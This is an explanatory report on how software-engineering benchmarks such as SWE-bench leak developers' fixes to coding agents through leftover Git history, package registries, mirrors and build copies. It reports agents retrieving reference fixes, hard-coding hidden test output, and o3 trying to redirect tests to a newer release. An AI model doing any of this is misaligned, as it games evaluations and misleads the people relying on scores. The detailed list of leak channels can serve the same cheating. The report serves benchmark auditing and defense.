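# How software-engineering benchmarks leak the fix to the agents they test

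## What does a repository benchmark measure, and what counts as future state?

A software-engineering benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The best-known kind takes its tasks from the history of real open-source projects. The AI system receives a bug report and the project's code from shortly before the developers fixed the bug. It has to fix the bug itself, and automatic tests check the result. The developers' fix already exists, usually in public, so the score measures repair skill only if the system cannot look up that fix.

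These benchmarks test coding agents, which are language models that work through a harness. The harness is the code that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools such as a command line, sets its network access and passes its finished changes to the grader. An agent can use the command line to read any accessible data, which has often included the project's own record of how its developers fixed the bug.

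### How a task is made

Repository benchmarks are built from the records of ordinary software development. Many open-source projects keep their code in Git, a program that stores each change as a commit, and publish it on the hosting site GitHub. Users report bugs there by opening issues. Developers propose fixes as pull requests, and maintainers merge the ones they accept into the project.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this record into tasks in *SWE-bench*. They collected 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. For each of these candidates, they recorded the base commit, which is the snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and split the developers' changes by file path. Changes to test files went into a test patch, and all other changes became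 the reference fix, which many papers call the gold patch.

Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests from the affected files twice, first with only the test patch added to the base commit and then with the reference fix added too. A fail-to-pass test fails in the first run and passes in the second, so it detects the bug. A pass-to-pass test passes both times and can catch a repair that breaks something else. They discarded every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install. They also discarded those whose tests called a function or class introduced by the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, with an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests each.

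In a present-day run the agent starts in a task image, a container image that holds the repository at the base commit and the software it depends on. It gets the issue text and a shell. It does not get the hidden tests, that is, the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that will decide whether its patch passes. When the agent stops, the harness writes its edits out as a patch. The grader restores the base commit, adds the test patch, applies the agent's patch and runs the hidden tests. If B stands for the code at the base commit, T for the test patch and p for the agent's patch, the grade is

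resolved(p) = 1 if every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test passes on B + T + p, and 0 otherwise.

The resolve rate is the share of tasks with a grade of 1. The agent supplies only one term in the formula, p. The grade does not depend on the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, commands and their outputs. In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) describe how the SWE-bench family separates grading from the agent's work by taking the patch out of the agent's workspace and replaying it in a second container.

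Four benchmarks of this design matter most here. SWE-bench, from a group centred on Princeton University, has the 2,294 Python tasks just described. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that OpenAI made with the SWE-bench team because the full set contained vague issues and overly specific tests, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust, according to *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model report that uses it. For *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI assembled 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. They released 731 openly and kept the rest private.

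### The assumption behind the score

According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the benchmark is designed to give models "what a repository maintainer would see", meaning the code before the fix and the description of the issue. Reading a resolve rate as a measure of repair assumes that the agent knows only what a developer could have known at the base commit.

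Jimenez and colleagues kept only the issue comments that predate the pull request's first commit, so that the text given to models would not contain details of the solution. To keep the tasks reproducible, they mirrored each project with its whole history, branches and tags. They had little reason to filter that history, because the models of 2023 had no access to the copies. Each model received one prompt containing the issue and a few source files picked out by a search algorithm, and wrote a patch. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The stored history became a problem when evaluators began to give agents shell access to the repository, because setting the files back to the base commit does not by itself remove the later commits from Git's storage.

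SWE-Bench Pro deliberately gives the agent more information than the developer had. Its hidden tests often depend on particular names and interfaces, so Deng and colleagues provide a list of requirements, which they wrote while consulting the reference fix and the tests. If the task needs new functions or classes, they also provide the names and signatures. When they withheld this information, GPT-5's resolve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. The extra information is documented and the same for every model, whereas an accidental leak helps only the agents that happen to find it.

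### Future repository state and the runtime leak

Future repository state is any commit, file, release or discussion of the project that came after the base commit. It includes the reference fix and the tests that arrived in the same pull request. A runtime leak is a way for the agent to reach the reference fix while it works. Gupta and colleagues say the environment should expose only the source tree, the tests and dependencies that go with it, and the repository's history up to the base commit.

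Some future state doesn't reveal the answer, such as a later correction to the documentation of an unrelated module. But an agent can learn about the fix without finding the exact commit that made it. Other sources listed by Gupta and colleagues include merge commits, release commits, nearby commits that contain the same edit, and commit messages that identify where the fault is without showing the repair. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing faults in distributed systems, the names of the working directories contained the original issue number, which agents could use to find the fix. *DistDebug-Bench* replaced those names and removed the later commits.

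An agent can legitimately read commits from before the base commit, as developers often do to learn why a line looks the way it does. Under the rules in *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, a leak is a commit that postdates the base commit, cites the same issue and touches the same files as the reference fix. Reading an earlier version of a file is not a leak, nor is comparing two releases that both predate the base commit. Text that matches the reference fix does not count either if it is already in the files at the base commit, as happens when the fix only moves or re-indents existing code, or when the agent copies a pattern from one file in the project to a neighbouring one.

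This boundary is harder to apply to regressions, which are bugs that return after an earlier repair. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from bluemonday, a Go library that strips dangerous markup from web pages. With the project's full history available, the agent looked for the original fix, found a commit with the same change as the upstream repair, and followed it almost line for line. Its last message referred to "the fix pattern used before". The paper treats the case as a leak through history, and adds that for regressions even an older commit, on a different file, may contain the answer. But an older commit is not future state, and a maintainer would have been glad to find it. The paper's default harness deletes all history and leaves a single commit, which prevents such leaks but also removes evidence that a real developer would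 have had. Keeping the history up to the base commit, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, fits the stated premise better. An evaluator who wants to measure reasoning from the code alone might still prefer to delete it all.

### Faults that resemble a runtime leak

A model may be able to reproduce a fix from memory before the run begins, because the projects in these benchmarks are public and their later versions have probably been in most models' training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, found that each model they tested could reproduce patch or test content from memory for more than 18% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, without access to the repository. Researchers call this contamination, and the remedies for it do not prevent runtime leaks. SWE-Bench Pro is the clearest example. To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues chose projects under copyleft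 licences, which they expected to discourage AI companies from training on the code, and bought private code from start-ups. Yet Gupta and colleagues found later commits still within the agent's reach in the public task images, which left the fix available during a run.

The issue text can also contain the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests and identified solution leakage as one pattern among the suspicious ones. It counted comments on the issue as well as its description, but Jimenez and colleagues had not given models the separate field of developers' hints in their own experiments, so the exposure depends partly on the harness. Brand and Denain reject the word "leak" here. They cite an issue from the mathematics library sympy whose reporter suggested a repair slightly different from the one the maintainers merged,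 and they note that many projects ask reporters for such suggestions. They seem right that this is not a leak of future state, because a developer at the base commit would have read the same suggestion. The task is still easier than it looks, so the score should be interpreted with care.

Tampering with the grader is further removed from leaking the fix, because the agent interferes with the machinery that checks its answer instead of obtaining the answer. It might, for instance, submit changes that alter what the test run reports. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits ten agent benchmarks for such weaknesses. It treats reference answers left within the agent's reach as one class of flaw, and failures to isolate or distrust the agent's output as others. A reviewer can discover tampering by running the program, since the bug is still there, but this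 won't expose a patch copied from the reference fix, which does repair the bug.

### One bug, three routes to the same patch

An invented example makes the difficulty plain. Suppose that a small Python library exports tables in pages, and that a user opens an issue: "Export loses the last rows." The library works out the number of pages with

`pages = len(rows) // size`

which rounds down. With 25 rows and a page size of 10 it produces two pages, and the last five rows vanish. The developers' reference fix rounds up instead:

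`pages = (len(rows) + size - 1) // size`

The fail-to-pass test exports 25 rows and expects three pages. A pass-to-pass test exports 20 rows and expects two, as before.

One agent exports a table of 25 rows, counts the rows that come back, traces the loss to the division and writes the second line. Its patch is a derived fix. Another agent runs on a model whose training data included the current version of the library, and it opens the file and at once writes the same line from memory. A third agent searches the repository's history, finds the later commit that closed the issue and copies the line from it, so its patch is a retrieved fix.

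All three hand in the same p, so the grader computes the same B + T + p for each and gets 1. More tests would not distinguish them, because the derived and retrieved fixes are identical and pass the same tests. A close match with the reference fix does not prove copying either, because a bug this small has only a few sensible fixes.

The agents differ in how they reached the fix, which the patch doesn't show. The trajectory would show the third agent opening the later commit. It would help much less with the second agent, because recall requires no command, and a model that remembers the line may look just like one that spotted the rounding error on first reading.

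## Why does a repository set back to an old commit still contain the fix?

The third agent could copy the fix because its repository still held the later commit, even though every file in the working directory was in its old state. Git stores a project's commits separately from the files a developer edits. Setting a repository back to the base commit replaces those files but leaves the stored commits unchanged.

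### What Git stores

The store is a database of objects, and Git's documentation describes four types: blobs, trees, commits and tag objects. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree represents a directory by listing names, each with the ID of a blob or another tree. Git computes each object's ID from its type and contents, and never changes an object after creating it. An edited file therefore becomes a new blob with a new ID, and the old blob stays as it was.

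A commit holds the ID of the tree for the project's top directory, which makes it a snapshot of the whole project. It also records a message, who wrote the change and when, who committed it and when, and the IDs of its parent commits. The first commit in a project has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a merge commit, which joins separate lines of work, has two or more. Git stores snapshots rather than edits, so when a developer asks what a commit changed, Git compares its snapshot with its parent's. The snapshots take little space because Git reuses unchanged files. A commit that changes two files in a project of a thousand adds two blobs and reuses the other 998.

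This design exposes the fix in more than one place. The difference between the fixing commit and its parent is the reference fix, plus any tests the developers added in the same commit. Every later snapshot also contains the repaired code until someone changes it again, so an agent can find the fix by comparing the file in a later, unrelated commit with the one in the working directory.

Git compresses many objects into a packfile to save space and send them over a network efficiently. The same packfile can contain objects from before and after the base commit. Because the packfile is compressed, an evaluator who does a plain-text search of the repository's folder for a line of the fix will probably find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the fix is gone.

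### Git references and reachability

Object IDs are long strings of digits and letters, so Git lets people name commits with pointers called Git references. A branch is a Git reference that moves to the new commit each time a developer commits on that branch. A tag normally stays where someone put it, and projects commonly use tags to mark releases. Some tags point directly to a commit, while others point to a tag object, which contains a message and points to the commit. `HEAD` is a special Git reference that records which branch is current, or points directly to a commit if no branch is current.

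Cloning a repository means copying it from elsewhere. According to Git's page on cloning, the command creates another kind of Git reference, called a remote-tracking branch, for each branch in the source repository. A remote-tracking branch has a name such as `origin/main` and records where the source branch stood when the two repositories last communicated.

Git also keeps a reflog, which records the commits that each branch, each remote-tracking branch and `HEAD` have pointed to. It lets a developer recover a commit after moving a branch by mistake. Cloning a repository does not copy its reflog, so the entries that matter for a benchmark are those Git wrote while someone was building the task image.

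Git never deletes a reachable object, which is one that can be found by following links from a Git reference or a reflog entry. There are three kinds of links: from a tag to whatever it tags, from a commit to its parents and its tree, and from a tree to the files and directories in it. A commit contains the IDs of its parents but not of its children, which don't exist yet when it is created, so following links from an old commit leads only to earlier commits. The ordinary history listing starts at `HEAD`, so a repository with `HEAD` set back to the base commit can look clean while its database still holds later commits.

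Git can set a repository's files back to an old commit in two ways, and neither deletes the later commits. Checking out the old commit copies its snapshot into the working directory and points `HEAD` at it. Resetting a branch points the branch at the old commit and, with the right option, also replaces the working files. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, an investigation of how coding models behave on hard repository tasks, notes that people usually build environments for these tasks by cloning the full upstream repository and resetting it to the base commit. Unless they then clean the repository, the later history, including the fix, stays in it.

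### An example with six commits

Suppose that the table-exporting library has six commits in a line. The arrows run from each commit to its parent.

```
A <-- B <-- C <-- D <-- E <-- F
            |           |     |
       base commit     fix   v1.5
```

C is the base commit, where the export still loses the last rows. D corrects a page of documentation. E rounds the page count up and adds the test that expects three pages for 25 rows. F changes the version number, and the maintainers tag it as release `v1.5`.

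An evaluator clones the library. Git copies all six commits and the tag, and creates a local branch `main` and a remote-tracking branch `origin/main`, both pointing to F. The evaluator then resets `main` to C. The working files return to their old state, the bug is back, and the history of `main` lists only C, B and A. Finally, the evaluator removes the remote, the repository's record of where it was cloned from, and Git also deletes `origin/main`. The following table shows which commit each pointer or log leads to at each stage.

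| Pointer or log | After cloning | After resetting `main` to C | After removing the remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | F | C | C |
| `origin/main` | F | F | deleted |
| Tag `v1.5` | F | F | F |
| Reflog of `main` | F | F and C | F and C |
| `ORIG_HEAD` | absent | F | F |

Removing the remote deleted one pointer to F but no commits. No branch now includes any commit after C, but an ordinary release tag still points to F, whose parent is E, so the reference fix and its test are both still reachable.

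### What else can keep the fix

Deleting the tag would not be enough. When the evaluator reset `main`, Git recorded the move in the reflogs of `main` and `HEAD`, and both still contain the ID of F. The reset also created `ORIG_HEAD`, the reference in the table's last row. According to Git's documentation on naming commits, commands that move `HEAD` "in a drastic way" save its previous position there. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, describes this as part of what a user requests by resetting. It helps a developer who resets to the wrong place, but in a task image it leaves a pointer to a commit made after the base commit.

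`git fetch`, the command that downloads new commits from another repository, leaves a similar record called `FETCH_HEAD`. According to Git's glossary, this record may list several object IDs, each with a note of where it came from. A builder who fetches after cloning, for example to get one missing commit, may therefore leave behind a later commit's ID and the upstream address, even after removing the remote.

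Real projects also have many more branches than the example. Developers keep branches for old releases, unfinished features and experiments, and any of these may contain E. Git also creates references when a developer shelves unfinished edits with `git stash` or searches for the commit that introduced a bug with `git bisect`. Someone who checks only the branches and tags will miss these references.

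The fix may also lie outside the folder that the evaluator cleaned. Git can attach several working directories, called worktrees, to one repository. Each has its own `HEAD`, but they share most of the repository's data, so a worktree opened at C still gives access to later commits. A repository can also read objects from a second database, called an alternate, and deleting objects from the repository's own database does not remove them from the alternate. A submodule, which is a separate project's repository embedded in the main one, has its own history.

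Once the evaluator has removed every Git reference and log entry that leads past C, commits D, E and F become unreachable but remain on the disk. Git deletes unreachable objects only during a housekeeping operation called garbage collection, and its default settings protect people from losing work. According to Git's manual page for garbage collection, reflog entries expire after 90 days, or after 30 if the branch's current tip no longer leads to them, as is the case for F here. Git then keeps any unreachable object modified within the last two weeks, along with everything reachable from it, because another Git process may have written the object but not yet referenced it.

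These defaults suit a developer's laptop much better than a task image. A builder typically clones, resets and saves the image in one sitting, so all the objects are still within the two-week grace period. Garbage collection with default settings would keep D, E and F at that point even if nothing pointed to them. Waiting doesn't solve the problem either, because Git deletes nothing until housekeeping runs. Housekeeping runs automatically only after certain commands, and then only if the repository has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles. A fresh clone is normally far below both limits, so a saved image can contain the fix for years. To remove E, an evaluator has to delete the pointers, expire the reflogs and prune without the grace period.

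An auditor who searches only Git's list of dangling commits for the fix's ID can also miss it. Git calls an unreachable object dangling only if no other object points to it. In the example, F would be dangling, but the fix, E, would not, because F still lists E as its parent. The auditor could find E by following the parent link from F.

### When the answer lies in the past

In the six-commit example, a repository that contained only A, B and C would not reveal the fix. But developers sometimes make the same change more than once, so an earlier instance may remain even after all future state is removed.

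Backports are one source of this repetition. Many projects maintain an old release alongside the current one and copy bug fixes from the main branch to the old release's branch. Git's cherry-pick command does this by applying the change from one commit to another branch as a new commit. The new commit has a different ID and parent, but it usually contains the same edit.

Suppose the library has a maintenance branch, `1.4`, that split off at B. After committing E, the developers copy the repair to that branch as E′. For the task that starts at C, E′ is just more future state, but it means an evaluator must look for copies of the fix as well as the fixing commit.

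The case is less clear if the benchmark takes its task from the backport. The base commit is then the last commit on `1.4` before E′, and E′ is the reference fix. If `1.4` gained another commit between E and E′, E is older than the base commit, and a rule that removes only later commits would keep it. If `1.4` gained no such commit, E is newer than the base commit, and the same rule would remove it. A rule that keeps only ancestors of the base commit would remove E in both cases, because E can't be reached by following parent links from the base commit. The maintainer who made the backport had access to E. If the agent does too, the task measures whether it can find a change and adapt it to older code, rather than whether it can work out the repair. Gui also notes that developers may merge a newer patch back into an old branch, so a repository can contain newer history for legitimate reasons.

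Dates are also an unreliable boundary because a fix can be committed before the base commit but merged after it. For example, a developer may commit a fix to a separate branch on Monday, a colleague may add the future base commit to the main branch on Tuesday, and the maintainers may merge the fix on Thursday. Ancestry is the better test because it identifies exactly the history that produced the code given to the agent.

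If a bug was fixed once and later came back, the earlier fix is normally an ancestor of the base commit, so even a check that allows only ancestors will not exclude it. The same is true when maintainers merge a fix, revert it because it broke something else, and later merge it again.

| Commit containing the answer | Dated before the base commit? | Ancestor of the base commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference fix on the main branch | Usually not | No |
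| Copy of that fix on a maintenance branch | Usually not | No |
| Original fix, when the task is its backport | Only if the old branch gained a commit between the fix and the backport | No |
| Earlier fix of a bug that has returned | Yes | Usually yes |

The bluemonday case belongs in the last row. The bug was in how the library lowercased HTML tag names before comparing them. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The harness variant with the full upstream history was a control, and the researchers left it out of their main results.

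According to the bug report, the problem was a regression of an earlier one, issue 56. Before editing anything, the agent decided to look for the original repair. It searched the history once for the issue number and found the commit that it then followed. Its patch passed both the test that reproduces the vulnerability and the test that the library's developers had written for their own fix.

The paper calls the search "a perfectly reasonable strategy for understanding a regression" and says that a developer would have done the same. It still classes the case as leakage and blames the benchmark, because a workspace that includes the project's history already contains the fix. There is a good argument for this view, since people read a score on vulnerability repair as evidence that a model could repair a vulnerability for which no fix exists, and following an earlier diff is weak evidence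 of that. The case study describes one run with the history present, so it doesn't establish whether the agent could have repaired the bug without it.

One argument against deleting the history is that the task's own text may refer to it. The report pointed the agent to issue 56, and if a harness deletes the history but keeps that sentence, the agent can't follow the reference. Deletion may also fail to remove the precedent. If the earlier repair was in a different file that is still in the project, the agent can read the repaired code in the snapshot at the base commit. Programmers routinely copy patterns from neighbouring files, and the rules in *FrogNano* would not count it as a leak if an agent did the same. Gui's definition of honest work also covers "the history that produced" the repository at the given commit. The violations it describes involve seeking information from after that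 commit or material that encodes the answer itself.

In a benchmark meant to put the agent in a maintainer's position, using an earlier fix is ordinary engineering, provided that the fix is an ancestor of the base commit. The bluemonday variant did not enforce that condition, because it also kept later commits. Cutting the history at the base commit would make the test fairer. But if the commit for issue 56 was already in the history at that point, the agent would have found it there too, and the task would still be a poor measure of independent repair. Evaluators can check for this weakness in the choice of task in advance by comparing each reference fix with the changes made by the base commit's ancestors. Tasks with a close match could stay in the benchmark under a separate heading, since finding and adapting a precedent is also a useful skill.

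## Where else in the environment or on the web can the fix be found?

Suppose the evaluator of the table-exporting library has permanently removed commits D, E and F from the task image. The project's GitHub page still shows the pull request that introduced E. The package registry, the public server from which people install the library, still offers release `v1.5`. If another tool in the image depends on the library, the image may also contain an installed copy of `v1.5`. An agent that finds any of these can copy the corrected page count without using the repository's history.

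### The upstream project

The upstream project is the developers' own public copy of the code, usually on a code host such as GitHub. The merged pull request there shows the reference fix, the tests, and often the reviewers' discussion. The current version of the source file contains the repaired code unless someone has rewritten it since. A fresh clone includes every later commit, so it restores any that the evaluator removed from the agent's copy. All of this is future repository state, because the code host shows the project as it is on the day of the run, often years after the base commit.

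*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares harnesses for coding models, audited early runs in which agents had network access. The audit checked for four kinds of lookup: GitHub search results, commit patches, pull-request diffs, and repaired files from the raw-file server. DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix in 312 trials, and in 152 of those they cited the task's own issue or pull-request number. Links in the issue text can also lead to the fix. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), which tests whether an index of the codebase helps a coding agent, removed the task's own links from the problem statements to prevent this.

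A lookup can expose more than the agent asks for. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 asked GitHub which files a merged pull request had changed. GitHub's reply also contains the diff of each file, so an evaluator who allowed the request because file names seemed a harmless hint would expose the whole fix.

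Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe an attempted clone from their work at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. In a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites, the agent tried to clone Django's public repository into a temporary folder and search its commits for the class name `ExpressionWrapper`. The command failed with exit code 128, which Git normally returns after a fatal error, so the agent got nothing from it. If the clone had succeeded, the agent would have had a second repository, with its own history, beside the one that the evaluator had prepared.

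### Later releases in package registries

A release made after the fix normally contains the repaired code. Python packages usually include readable source files, so an agent can download a later release and read the repaired version of the file it is supposed to fix. Evaluators often leave package registries reachable because agents need them to install dependencies, but those registries also offer later releases of the project under test. Jain's stricter harness, for instance, still allowed access to a list of approved registries. Such a harness still exposes the fix unless it also blocks the project's own package.

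Adams and colleagues also describe an agent that tried to download release 4.3 of astropy, a Python library for astronomy, to read an earlier version of the function it was repairing. This command failed too, with exit code 127, which usually means that the shell could not find a program. Adams and colleagues present the case as a search for a reference solution, but the agent described 4.3 as "a much older version (before the recent changes)". If it was right, the release was not future repository state, and *FrogNano*'s rules would allow the comparison. The example is therefore better evidence that agents turn to registries than that they get later fixes there.

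CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has firmer evidence. When CAISI evaluated OpenAI's o3 model on SWE-bench Verified, the model used package managers to install the latest version of a library and then read the source. It also read newer code directly on GitHub.

### Mirrors, archives and copies of the benchmark

Blocking one code host leaves copies of its files available elsewhere. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark on replacing vulnerable dependencies, blocks GitHub as well as jsDelivr, raw.githack and Sourcegraph, three services that deliver files from GitHub repositories. Adams and colleagues saw agents look for reference implementations in web archives and on Bitbucket, another code host, though some of these attempts failed. An archived page exposes the fix only if the archive saved the page after the developers published the fix. A mirror that is kept up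 to date with the project will normally include it.

Release notes and changelogs expose less of the fix. They may identify the faulty behaviour and the release that corrected it without showing code, but this can still save the agent much of the diagnosis. *VulnBump* lets agents read changelogs and migration guides hosted outside GitHub. That suits its tasks, since a developer upgrading a dependency would read about the new release. In a bug-repair task, however, notes written after the base commit describe work that the agent is supposed to do itself.

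Web pages about a benchmark can expose more than the upstream project does. Any page that republishes a task with its answer was published after the base commit. Jain reports that one agent found a mirror of SWE-bench with the hidden tests and the reference fix. Access to the tests can let an agent pass without fixing the bug. Another agent, for example, obtained hidden test files and wrote into its patch the exact error text that a test expected.

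Sites that host benchmark data may also host the answers. According to CAISI's *Background*, an introduction to its work on cheating in evaluations, Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. Many of the benchmarks were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and blocking the site lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Those benchmarks consisted of questions, so the figure is not an estimate of the effect on repository repair.

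Some web searches are harder to classify as cheating. In a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent searched for similar problems and found a small image-rendering program on the website of the program's developer. The program had inspired the task but was not a copy of its solution. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because engineers ordinarily relate new problems to solved ones. The Terminal-Bench task has no base commit, but the same question arises when an agent repairing a repository reads how an unrelated project handled a similar bug.

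### Copies inside the task image

An agent without network access can still search the rest of the task image. Building a software project tends to leave copies of it there. Python's build tools can copy the modules into a folder called `build/lib` and pack the project into a wheel, an archive ready for installation. An ordinary installation then copies the files into the folder where Python looks for packages. Package managers such as Conda also keep downloaded packages in a cache. Git does not normally track these copies, so cleaning the Git history does not remove them.

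Whether a copy of the project contains the fix depends on how the benchmark made the task. In SWE-bench, a copy built from the base commit has the same bug as the working files, so it doesn't reveal the fix. A copy does leak the fix if someone built it from a later commit, or if an installer fetched a later release to meet another package's requirements.

*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finished codebase, runs its tests to trace which functions a feature uses, and removes those functions. The agent then has to write the feature again. Any copy of the codebase made before the removal contains the answer, even if its date and version number match the task exactly. An evaluator who looks only for later versions would miss such a copy. Zhou and colleagues also give the agent a list of prohibited web addresses, but the list doesn't cover copies on the disk.

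In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found agents using such copies during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. For coding tasks, the reward came mainly from passing tests. On a Django task in SWE-bench, the model retrieved the fix from Git history, changed the target function and checked the result. In CodeWorld, a training environment built by adapting FeatureBench's method, it copied an implementation from `build/lib` into the folder where the feature was missing. On a FeatureBench task, it recovered the code from a second copy of the project's source in a parallel directory, then repaired the import errors this caused. The researchers also report that models found the target code in wheel archives and Conda caches.

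In one early training run, the model exploited exposed reference implementations in 12.33% of all CodeWorld trajectories and in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. These figures come from training, so they do not measure how much leaked copies raised benchmark scores. They also count leftover copies together with other exposed implementations. Still, they suggest that leftover copies are more than a minor hazard.

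Files left over from building the benchmark are another source. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, repaired 40 task images in its first round. The problems included instructions that did not follow the standard template, as well as leaked test files and fixtures (the sample data that tests read). These files can reveal the expected output even if no copy of the repaired source remains.

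A builder may also clone the repository from another folder on the same machine. If that folder ends up in the image, it may still contain the full history after the builder cleans the clone. In an environment with no later commits and no network, Gui observed agents looking for such a folder and searching installed packages and caches for newer source or hidden tests. The original folder was gone, and the image had only a minimal set of packages and no separately installed source code.

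Gui puts these searches in the most severe of three categories because they go furthest beyond what an engineer could legitimately use. That seems right for searches for hidden tests, but less convincing as a rule for all inspection of installed software, since developers often list packages or read a dependency's source to understand a failure. What the agent was looking for, and whether it opened another copy of the project it was repairing, matter more than whether it left the repository folder.

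### The jq case

A program can reveal that a fix exists even if it contains no readable source code. Jain describes a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 issue in jq, a command-line program for processing JSON data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the system image was newer than the fix, so the program worked correctly. The agent inferred that the developers had already solved the issue and started looking for their fix instead of deriving its own.

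The installed program gave the agent a clue about the future, though not the reference fix itself. An agent could also use such a program to check what output a correct repair should produce. Searching the image for the text of the fix would miss this leak, because a compiled program does not normally contain its source code. An evaluator could catch it by checking that the bug appears in every copy of the program the agent can run.

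### What CAISI found in its own evaluations

CAISI searched logs it had collected for other purposes. In their overview, Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" to mean access to information that improperly reveals a task's solution. The term covers web lookups, later commits and files left in the environment. In the other kind of cheating, which they call "grader gaming", a model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. CAISI counts behaviour as cheating if it stops the evaluation from measuring what its designers intended, even if the model breaks no stated rule.

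CAISI had one run per model on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It found two in which o3 solved the task by reading a newer version of the code, and none for the other models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Hamin and Edelman put successful solution contamination at no less than 0.1% of the logs and grader gaming at 0.2%. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, they put solution contamination at 0.3%, from agents that found published walkthroughs or answers online.

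CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains how it found these cases. Several language models read each log and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked the successful ones. The method could miss cases, and the logs come from models from 2025 or earlier. Jain's audit of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro found upstream lookup in 57% of trajectories, so CAISI's low rates are a poor guide to newer agents.

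CAISI also found near misses. Opus 4 viewed later commits, including one that changed tests related to its issue, but it never viewed the reference fix. o3 tried to make the tests load a newer installed release instead of the code it was supposed to repair, but this never worked. In Cybench, CAISI found a solution in a configuration file that the agents could access.

CAISI had allowed the network access behind the o3 lookups so that agents could install packages. It learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran the same benchmark offline. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setting was preferred, and CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline.

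The table below lists the channels outside the cleaned repository.

| Channel | What it exposes | Does cleaning Git history close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull request on a code host | Reference fix, its tests and often the discussion | No |
| Current source file on a code host | Repaired code | No |
| Fresh clone of the project | All later commits on its branches | No; it brings back the deleted history |
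| Later release in a package registry | Repaired source or a repaired program | No |
| Release notes and changelogs | Description of the bug or the repair | Only copies stored in later commits |
| Mirrors and web archives | Copies of upstream files and pages | No |
| Pages that republish the benchmark | Reference fix and hidden tests | No |
| Installed packages and package caches | Repaired code, or a feature that the evaluator cut out | No |
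| Build outputs and parallel source directories | Repaired code, or a feature that the evaluator cut out | No |
| Original folder from which the builder cloned | Full history, including the fix | No; it needs separate cleaning or removal |
| Leftover test files and fixtures | Expected behaviour or output | No |
| Installed program newer than the bug | Evidence that a fix exists, and the correct behaviour | No |

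## Which benchmarks leaked their fixes, and how was it discovered?

Researchers first noticed the leak in the Git history of SWE-bench's task images, before anyone had publicly shown an agent using it. Over the following year, people found the same leak in four related benchmarks, and it kept reappearing in SWE-bench runs after the maintainers repaired it.

### An early warning

In July 2025 an engineer at Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations of AI models, described how to shrink SWE-bench's full set of task images from 684 GiB to 67 GiB, mostly by storing shared material once. Git history was an obvious target because, in a typical Django image, it accounted for 291 of the 330 MB in the top layer, which differs from task to task.

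The engineer asked whether the images should contain the history at all. SWE-bench's build script cloned the whole upstream repository, reset it to the base commit and removed the remote. As in the six-commit example, these steps leave tags, reflogs and later commits behind. The engineer thought a model should see the past history, as a human developer would, but nothing from after the merge. The post listed later tags and dangling commits as two ways "a sophisticated cheating model" might still reach the fix.

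The engineer considered this "unlikely to be a problem currently" and kept the history because Epoch wanted its images to match those from the original script. That was reasonable for a project about disk space, but Epoch published 2,290 images with the weakness its engineer had described.

### Issue 465

In September 2025 Jacob Kahn of Meta filed issue 465 in SWE-bench's GitHub repository, with trajectories of agents reading future repository state. In one, Claude 4 Sonnet was working on pytest-6202, a task from the Python testing tool pytest. The agent searched the commit history, which still included commits made after the base commit, and found the developers' fix. It reasoned that later versions of pytest had already corrected the bug and that it should make the same change to version 5.2.4.

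Members of the SWE-bench team responded publicly that this was an ordinary bug. They had written code to remove the later history and thought it was enough. They fixed the bug and began releasing new images without the relevant commits.

The team also defended the results already on its leaderboard. One member wrote that the flaw had affected very few agents, in very few of their runs, and had not changed the overall trends. Others said they had read many trajectories and seen the behaviour only in recent models. They suggested these models might have learned it during reinforcement learning.

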